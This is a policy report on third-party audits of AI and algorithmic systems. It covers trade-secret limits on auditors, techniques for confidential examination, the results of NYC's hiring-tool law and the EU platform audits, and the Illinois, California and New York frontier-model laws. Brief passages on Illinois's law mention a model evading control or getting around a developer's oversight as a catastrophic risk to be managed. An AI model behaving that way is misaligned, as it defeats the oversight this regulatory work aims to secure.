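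In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's challenge to it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed. The order is preliminary and covers only a high-level summary, but it suggests that describing the industry in general terms is not enough, and that a company may have to identify the secret and show how the disclosure would reveal it.

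### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Governments that want to require audits may also have to consider their trade agreements. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each member from demanding access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person or company from another member. The same applies to an "algorithm expressed in that source code", where "algorithm" means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

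As an exception, regulators and courts can require a company to make the code available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Suppose Canada required every hiring program to pass an outside audit, including a review of its code, before anyone could sell it. An American vendor could object that this is a general duty rather than a specific investigation, and that a private firm, not a regulator, does the audit. Critics of such clauses fear that this reading would prevent governments from requiring audits before release. Supporters reply that "inspection" and "examination" are broad enough to cover a regulator's routine checks.

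The critics' reading is plausible, but it would block less than they sometimes suggest. Canada could still require auditors to test the running program and read its logs, since neither involves source code, and could leave any review of the code to the regulator. The agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect health, might also allow some requirements that the clause would otherwise block. It is less clear how the clause applies to model weights, since no programmer wrote them as instructions.

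The USMCA's source-code clause protects only foreign owners, so it would not stop Illinois from requiring an audit of OpenAI. The equivalent clause in the CPTPP, a trade agreement among countries mostly around the Pacific, covers only mass-market software and doesn't mention algorithms. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom confirms that its general exceptions can apply to certification procedures. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, to give Congress room to regulate technology companies, but this didn't change the USMCA.

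### What a hired auditor agrees to

A contract can restrict an auditor much more than trade secret law does. A typical non-disclosure agreement defines what is confidential, allows the auditor to use it only for the audit, and requires the return or destruction of all copies afterwards. If the definition covers "all information received during the engagement", it includes an embarrassing test result even if that result is not a trade secret.

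The company usually also reviews a draft of the report. This review is useful if the company can only point out factual errors and passages that would reveal a secret, and the auditor decides what to change. A right to redact lets the company remove passages itself, and a veto lets it stop publication. Even without a veto, the company can delay the report until the findings are out of date, unless the contract sets a deadline for its review.

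Readers of a redacted report need to know at least where the gaps are and why the company made them. The public may not learn that anything is missing unless the company lets the auditor publish the main terms of their contract, as OpenAI did with METR.

Confidentiality also matters to companies that might otherwise accept audits. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups ask that auditors have a professional duty to protect trade secrets unless the law compels disclosure. Accountants and lawyers already have similar duties, so the request is reasonable, provided the duty doesn't extend to hiding bad results.

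### Illinois's rules and Anthropic's proposal

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits from 2028. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules that would give outside evaluators more control over what they publish.

| | Illinois law | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | Unredacted risk reports, the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions |
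| Handling of secrets | The developer may restrict notes and copying, require on-site review and impose confidentiality | The evaluator may not copy, keep or disclose confidential information |
| Who publishes the findings | The developer, within 30 days of receiving the report | The evaluator |
| Who explains redactions | The developer | The developer notes their nature; the evaluator judges whether they are appropriate and important |

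Both laws allow developers to redact public documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, security or national security, or to comply with other laws. In Illinois the developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the full report while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

However, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive only the redacted version, even if they ask for access to the report. The officials who enforce the law therefore can't routinely check whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a failure. The auditor could tell them, but the Act doesn't expressly allow this, and the developer can require the auditor to keep information confidential. Any unredacted report or auditor's working papers that the state does obtain are exempt from public-records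 requests.

The limits on taking notes could also conflict with the Act's requirement that auditors follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards normally require enough records for another experienced auditor to understand the work, which an auditor who can't write anything down can hardly produce. The Act would allow a developer to solve this problem by letting the auditor keep full notes in a locked room on the developer's premises.

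Anthropic's proposal handles redactions better. An evaluator who has read the redacted passages can tell the public whether they change the conclusion, without revealing their contents. The evaluator could also publish concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic would add a useful test for the developer's own risk reports. Someone reading the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the information.

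The proposal is less clear about what counts as confidential. Its examples include a model's architecture, cost and size, but it gives no complete list and doesn't specify who settles disagreements. Evaluators would "generally" be free to publish the rest, and a developer's lawyers could easily use the word "generally" to argue for exceptions. These gaps would matter less if a regulator could see the full report and decide what is confidential, as the EU court requires for disputed secrets in credit scores.

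### Ways to examine a secret without releasing it

Auditors and companies can avoid some of these disputes by controlling how the auditor handles the evidence. The table compares four methods.

| Method | What it protects | Main costs | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Code, documents and weights, which stay in the building | Travel, supervision, and limited time and tools | Used in earnest, including at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach |
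| The auditor's code on the owner's server | Raw data, because the auditor receives only approved answers | Staff time to prepare fake data and review requests | Small studies of recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and Dailymotion |
| Secure hardware | Both sides' material, including the auditor's test questions | Special chips, engineering, and trust in the manufacturer | Mostly demonstrations |
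| Cryptographic proofs | Weights or data, while proving a specific claim about them | Far more computing than running the model normally | Mostly research on models smaller than the leading ones |

On-site review is the oldest of these. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes how the US government uses it for confidential statistics. Researchers enter a secure building without electronic devices, analyse the data on a secure computer and leave without their results. An employee reviews the project before sending them the results. These restrictions make copying difficult, but the auditor can't easily bring software or colleagues, and the owner's staff can see everything the auditor looks at.

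A company can also build an interface that lets auditors get answers to particular questions remotely. This is cheaper if many auditors ask the same thing, but an auditor with a new question has to wait for the company's engineers to add it.

OpenMined, an organisation that makes privacy software, proposes a more flexible system. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring program passes women and men at similar rates:

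1. The vendor loads the real application records onto its own server, along with fake records in the same format.
2. The auditor downloads the fake records and uses them to write a program that calculates the pass rates.
3. The vendor reads the auditor's program and approves or rejects it.
4. If the vendor approves, the server runs the program on the real records and the auditor receives only the pass rates.

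The auditor never sees an applicant's file. But the vendor can limit the scope of the audit by rejecting awkward questions, and the auditor has to trust that the real records are complete. A contract or statute could limit the grounds for rejecting a question. The auditor could also compare a sample of the records with those of an employer that uses the program.

Secure hardware reduces how much the developer and auditor must trust each other. A secure enclave is a chip with a secret key built in during manufacture, so people can encrypt material that only that chip can read. The chip also produces a fingerprint that identifies the software it is running. The developer can load a model and the auditor a set of test questions once both have checked that the software will release only the scores. The auditor is protected too, because the developer never sees the questions. The weak point is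 the chip itself, since researchers have found ways to extract data from several kinds of enclave.

To use a cryptographic proof, the developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a given answer from a given input, without revealing the weights. This would stop a developer from substituting answers, as in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. It would not show that customers use the same model unless the developer also supplied proofs for the answers they receive.

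None of these four methods guarantees that an auditor will learn what the company has left out. On-site review is still the most useful for auditing a whole company, because the auditor can ask staff what else exists.

### Is the secrecy necessary or convenient?

The case for secrecy is strongest for weights, because the developer can't take back a stolen copy. Publishing the details of a safeguard can help an attacker get around it. A small vendor's method may be almost all it has of value, and a competitor could copy it without paying to develop it. Each auditor adds to these risks, because they could leak a secret or have their laptop hacked. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators with sensitive access to have security that matches the damage a leak could do.

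There is also a good reason to hide some thresholds. If a bank publishes the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, criminals will avoid it. But the bank loses nothing by showing the pattern to a trustworthy auditor, so this is an argument only against publishing it.

However, several companies have used secrecy to avoid checks that would have revealed little of commercial value. SAS kept its method from its own customer, Houston, which was using the results to end people's careers. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK an explanation that didn't fit her score, then claimed a trade secret prevented it from giving a better one. xAI objected to publishing even a high-level summary. The California committee observes that the public can't easily judge whether the use of most AI systems is legal and ethical, because their design and effectiveness remain trade secrets.

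These examples come from disputes that reached a court or a legislature, so they probably overrepresent weak secrecy claims. Nobody has counted how often companies invoke secrecy in ordinary audits, or how often an independent reviewer would agree with them, so it is impossible to say whether most claims are justified.

Companies often appear to treat a good argument against publishing information as an argument against letting auditors inspect it. A company that refuses a confidential review should have to name the item it wants to protect and explain why on-site review would not protect it. It may be able to point to a real risk of theft for model weights, but it will usually struggle to give a reason for withholding the results of a fairness test.

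## What have required audits of hiring tools and online platforms achieved?

Two laws have required outside audits for long enough to show results. Few employers have published an audit under New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms, nearly all of which have published audits. Some platforms have since improved their notices and procedures, but there is no well-documented case of an audit changing how a platform ranks content.

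### What New York City requires

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement.

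The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law doesn't require any test for age or disability.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 70 of them are men, it interviews 7 per cent of the men and 3 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

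The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a material financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can pay for the audit. The employer posts a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and each group's rates and ratios.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000.

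Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.40 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit, so the employer has a reason not to publish it.

### Why employers can decide they are exempt

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if its output is the sole factor, if it is the most important factor, or if the employer uses it to override other conclusions, including human ones. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition.

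Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing a score of 35 out of 100 next to her CV. The employer can say that the recruiter relied mainly on the CV. The applicant can't see how much the score mattered, and the city may never check unless someone complains.

*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes how the law's scope narrowed during drafting. Large employers and vendors lobbied for changes. An early version made vendors responsible for the audits. The final version made employers responsible, although vendors often control the data.

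For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the audits that employers were supposed to publish. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95 per cent didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and some may have ignored it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is correct, and the study's title refers to this problem.

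Groves and the research group Data & Society interviewed 15 or 17 auditors and other experts (the report gives both numbers) between June 2023 and January 2024. The report identified only about 20 employers with published audits, but this doesn't independently confirm the website study, because many of the same researchers worked on both. The interviews are more useful for explaining what went wrong. Auditors routinely named access to data as their greatest obstacle, and they had no clear standards for their own role.

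They also said the law had helped by giving auditors a standard test and prompting some companies to adopt wider AI safeguards that they might not otherwise have considered. These reports come from people who sell audits or related services, and Groves doesn't measure whether hiring became fairer.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

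The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff also looked at 32 companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These were not proven violations, but the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

The department relied heavily on complaints and had received only two. Applicants who tried to complain might not have got through. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and only three reached the right place, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Employers that publish nothing are the most likely to escape notice, because their applicants may not know there is anything to report.

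The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Law firms warned employers throughout 2026 to expect stricter enforcement. In August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's findings among the main developments in workplace AI regulation. Better enforcement could lead more employers to publish audits, but it would not set a pass mark or require anyone to stop using a biased tool.

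### How the EU's platform audits work

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of every online platform and search engine above the Act's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and those it has chosen include social networks, shops, app stores and pornography sites. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, along with Reddit and the games platform Roblox (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*).

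The three new services have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The audited period starts at about the same time, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so ChatGPT's first report may not be ready until the end of 2027.

The Act limits long engagements and the sale of other services to the platform, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. But the platform chooses the auditor and checks whether it meets these conditions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. The platform must give the auditor access to all the data, systems, staff and premises needed for the work, and can't interfere with the report. This is far more access than New York's auditors can demand.

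The auditor must reach "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. For each legal duty, the conclusion is one of the following:

- positive: the platform complied;
- positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks;
- negative: the platform did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion using the same three terms. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why.

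### Counting the opinions

The accounting firm KPMG, which also audits some of the platforms, counted the audit results in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The first-round figures combine KPMG's percentages with a statement in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that only Wikipedia had no negative conclusions.

| Overall opinion | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
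|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 23 |

In 2025 Stripchat, a pornography site, received the positive opinion, and Snapchat received the "positive with comments". Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX should also have published reports but had not done so by December 2025.

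The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that some were still missing, so there is no complete count yet.

The overall opinions make the platforms look worse than the detailed conclusions do. In its reply to the 2025 audits, Google (2025) objected that its services received negative opinions even though the auditor found it complied with 94 per cent of the audited duties. It argued that a negative conclusion can come from poor record-keeping or an isolated event. This criticism of the overall opinion is fair, because a platform gets the same negative opinion for one missed deadline as for a general failure to protect children.

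The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Between the two rounds, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. These percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

Auditors don't always follow the rule even in their overall opinions. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusions in 2025, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram's auditor gave no opinion because of the same difficulty.

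### How auditors tested recommendation algorithms

If a platform offers several ways to rank what people see, the Act requires it to let them choose one and change their choice at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked this in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

For YouTube, the accounting firm EY changed the options and compared the recommendations before and after. It concluded that the choices influenced the main parameters of the algorithm. This did test the system's behaviour, but the report doesn't say how large the effect was, so a setting that changed one video in a hundred might have passed.

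EY did less for Facebook and Instagram. It confirmed that users could find and change the setting, and it used nearly identical wording for both platforms. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its algorithms, so it couldn't tell whether the options had worked throughout the period.

TikTok got a negative conclusion, while the other three platforms passed. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern of auditors who admit the limits of their evidence reaching more negative conclusions than those who don't publish support for their claims. Four public reports are a small sample, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence. Still, these results aren't good evidence that YouTube's controls worked better than TikTok's.

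EY's audits of Facebook and Instagram also missed a problem that campaigners had noticed. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Meta offered one but didn't save the user's choice. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found no criticism of this in the audit reports. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam judge ordered the company to preserve users' choice of feed.

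Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create accounts that behave like different kinds of users and record what the platform shows them. They cite a study that used a similar method on TikTok. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for showing 34 per cent of the videos seen by accounts that had never posted a comment.

### What auditors declined to judge

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. These included the Act's most important duties, which are to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections.

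EY's reason was that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) suggests another reason, which is that an auditor whose opinion later conflicts with the Commission's could face legal or professional trouble. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

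Holznagel argues that the Act doesn't allow auditors to skip these duties, and the reason given for skipping them is weak. Auditors rarely have all the evidence, and EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. The consultancy FTI showed that an auditor could do the work when it assessed X's handling of systemic risks, and reached negative conclusions, while the Commission was investigating the same issue.

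Auditors also declined to judge the algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not always work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements, although a possible malfunction is usually a reason to test a system. EY did check whether YouTube's documents and code matched its public description of the algorithm, but that check doesn't show whether the algorithm promotes harmful videos.

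EY's contract with Meta also excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definitions of vague words in the Act. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta set the threshold for Facebook at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. An auditor who accepts such definitions can check whether Facebook follows its own policy, but not whether the policy satisfies the Act.

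### Did the findings change anything?

A platform can avoid acting on an unfavorable audit, as X did. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and legal uncertainty. It hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO belongs to the industry group and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

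Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor, and FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across the site, arguing that checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. The Act lets a platform reject a recommendation if it publishes its reasons, so an audit alone can't settle this disagreement.

The European Commission can decide whether a platform has complied with the rules, and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It may use audit reports as evidence, but its best-known cases did not begin with them. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, months before the first audit reports. When it fined X in December 2025, it relied on its own findings, according to Albert.

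The AliExpress case reflects less well on the auditors. In 2024 KPMG gave no opinion on how the shopping site handled systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating. The Commission later found that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly and that sellers could easily get around its checks by listing products in the wrong category (datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #10*). It fined the company €550 million. An auditor with access to the site's data could have tested for these faults.

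Something similar happened with TikTok's advertising archive. KPMG had not audited the main duty concerning it, and TikTok changed its practices through binding commitments to the European Commission (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). A German court has also ordered TikTok to change parts of its website's recommendation system, according to MLex's *TikTok must change web-based recommender and reporting tools, German court rules*.

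Audits probably contributed to some smaller changes. Several platforms added contact points or support for more languages partway through the second audited period, and more platforms now describe the main factors behind their recommendations. The timing suggests that the first audits helped, but the platforms were also preparing for possible fines.

### Comparing the two laws

| | New York City | European Union |
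|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | In practice, the employer | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| What does the auditor measure? | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Compliance with dozens of duties, many of them vaguely worded |
| What must follow a bad result? | Publication | A public reply to each recommendation |
| Who can impose a penalty? | The city, for missing audits or notices | The Commission, for breaking the underlying duties |
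| How can a company avoid a bad report? | Decide that its tool isn't covered | Hire an auditor who will withhold judgement |

The EU's definition of scope works much better than New York's because anyone can look up the list of covered platforms and see that Temu's report is missing. New York has no list of employers that use hiring tools, so a missing audit is hard to notice. A public register of the tools in use would help more than a higher fine, because the city can't fine employers if it doesn't know they use the tools.

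New York's criterion is clearer than the EU's. Two auditors with the same records should calculate the same impact ratio, though that ratio is a narrow measure. Under the EU law, platforms don't agree on what counts as the "main parameters" of a recommendation algorithm. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that TikTok treats them as "broad categories of signals" and Snap as the primary factors that determine the output, while YouTube and X leave the term undefined.

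Auditors can check a vague duty with a specific test. The Act requires terms of service in plain language, for instance, and FTI checked X's terms with published readability tests. Auditors could do the same for recommendations by stating in advance how much a feed should change when a user turns off profiling.

### Are the audits getting better?

Defenders of these laws argue that early audits build skills and records that later audits can use. One of Groves's interviewees called Local Law 144 "the first pancake", meaning that first attempts are always pretty awful but make later ones better.

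The EU reports provide some support for this. Most auditors in the second round included a table of their conclusions on each duty, which few had done in the first. The reports also include definitions that were not previously public, such as Facebook's seven violations. Scott and Jahangir have put the reports into a searchable library, so readers can now check whether a platform fixed a fault found the year before.

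The fall in negative conclusions is weaker evidence. Four platforms were new in the second round, and X's negative conclusions disappeared after it replaced the auditor who had given them. Wikipedia kept the same auditor and went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform. KPMG's count may exaggerate that change, because the auditor judged whole articles of the Act and KPMG counted each judgement once for every duty in the article.

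The results for particular duties say more about what auditors have learned to test:

| Duty | Negative conclusions, 2024 | Negative conclusions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining recommendations and offering choices | 13–25% | 0% |
| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Telling people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved organisations | 0% | 23% |

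Auditors became much harsher about delays and missing notifications, which they can count in a platform's records. Either the auditors tested more thoroughly or the platforms got worse, and either way the auditors did more than approve whatever the client supplied. This change is the best evidence for the defenders' argument.

Auditors' negative conclusions about recommendation algorithms all disappeared within a year. KPMG still found that many platforms said too little about how they weigh different factors, and that none had internal controls that an auditor could rely on alone. The platforms may well have written better explanations, but the improvement can't show that the algorithms became safer, because the first round of audits gave no assurance on how the algorithms worked.

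There is less evidence from New York that required audits improve after a poor start. Nobody has repeated the 2024 search of the same employers' websites, so it is unclear whether more of them now publish audits. After two years of enforcement, the city was still missing problems that the Comptroller's staff found.

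## What do newer laws require of AI developers?

Most newer laws require developers of the most capable models to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but they don't require developers to let an outsider check whether they follow the plan. Illinois is the first US state to require that check, starting in 2028. The EU requires an outside examination of some AI products before sale, but most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, need only the developer's own assessment.

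### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to be audited if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would not need an audit, even if its model were as capable as OpenAI's.

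The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first crosses the thresholds if that is later. Developers' duty under Illinois law to write and follow a safety framework starts on the same day, so the first auditors may have little conduct to judge. The Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

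From 2027, large developers must also register with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those registered. Outsiders will therefore know which companies to ask for an audit, unlike in New York City.

### What the Illinois audit covers

Law firms have described the audit too broadly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and a client note from Cooley both describe an audit of compliance with the Act as a whole. The statute requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which is Section 10. Under that section, a large developer must:

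- publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about following the framework.

The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, which is in Section 15. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor may well read the incident records. But the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported serious incidents to the state.

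A "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evading control. The Act doesn't cover a chatbot that discriminates or leaves its users emotionally dependent on it.

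Suppose a developer's framework requires two separate safeguards to pass their tests before the company releases any model that can help make a biological weapon. If the auditor finds that the company released such a model after only one safeguard had passed, that is a material deviation that the report must describe. The same release would have complied with a framework that required only one safeguard, though the model would have been just as dangerous.

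The audit therefore shows whether the company followed rules that it largely wrote itself, not whether its model is safe. To check compliance with the ban on misleading statements, auditors may also need to look at the evidence for a company's claims about its model's risks, because it's hard to judge whether a claim is misleading without it. However, the ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company can be wrong about a risk without breaking the rule.

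The Act covers the internal use of models, such as the unreleased one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The company has to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of such models, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight.

### Access, the report and the penalties

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, subject to the security restrictions already described. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to query the models or interview staff. An auditor could argue that a model counts as "material", but the company could offer documents instead. Cen and Alur consider the ability to query a system the minimum access for any audit.

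The report must describe:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor must sign the report. The assessment of internal controls may be the most valuable part, because this is where an auditor can find that a safety team had no power to delay a release. The word "substantially" leaves room for disagreement. The Act also doesn't specify how certain the auditor must be, whereas the EU's platform audits require "reasonable" assurance.

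A developer that fails to have an audit can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost about the same, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a good one. But a company that skipped the audit would be breaking a well-publicised law, and could face further penalties for not publishing a report.

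### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins, the computing and revenue thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk are materially the same in California, New York and Illinois. Each state's law requires a framework, reports on new models and incident reports. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, and New York's is the same as Illinois's.

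Neither state requires an audit, but both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins treats that description as a commitment in the company's own words. The developer decides which third parties to invite and what to ask them.

California came close to requiring audits several times. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have made safeguards on powerful models "subject to third-party auditing", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In July 2025 the same committee added audits to SB 53 and approved the bill nine to none, despite objections from technology companies (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). The audits would not have started until 2030, but legislators still removed them, among the last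 amendments before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

Other California bills also lost their audit requirements. SB 243, on companion chatbots, became law without the audits that an earlier version had required. SB 503, on bias in health care, lost its audit clause while still before the legislature. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots, which had also required audits in an earlier version. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that no audit requirement for AI had yet become law in the state.

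*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts more weight on the lack of rules for auditors. It quotes a letter in which industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", without common procedures, professional standards or enough resources.

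The industry's complaint was accurate, but it was also a convenient reason to have no audits at all. A 2030 start date would have left more than four years to train auditors. California's September 2026 laws on auditors and verification organisations begin to set the rules, so the complaint is now a weaker argument against the next bill.

### Is disclosure enough?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule that named particular tests might be obsolete within a year. If companies have to publish their own plans, they can update them as the technology changes, and the government can hold the companies to what they published.

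This is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against the Illinois audit, which only checks whether the company ran the tests it chose for itself.

Supporters of audits doubt that the government can hold companies to their plans without outside checks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that without third-party verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only in the most blatant cases. If a developer skips a test it promised to run, the attorney general may never find out unless an employee complains. The memo also quotes the expert report that shaped SB 53, which gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public knowledge despite the available evidence.

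SB 53 relies partly on trust in companies, but it also gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026). The report explains that this approach is meant to produce evidence for later laws, but concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that serious incidents reach the government.

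Goyal and colleagues concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. According to a page from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold. Either way, much of what the public knows about them comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

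### Which systems need an outside check in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates products as well as the companies that build large models. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it can be sold, and the type of system determines who carries it out.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
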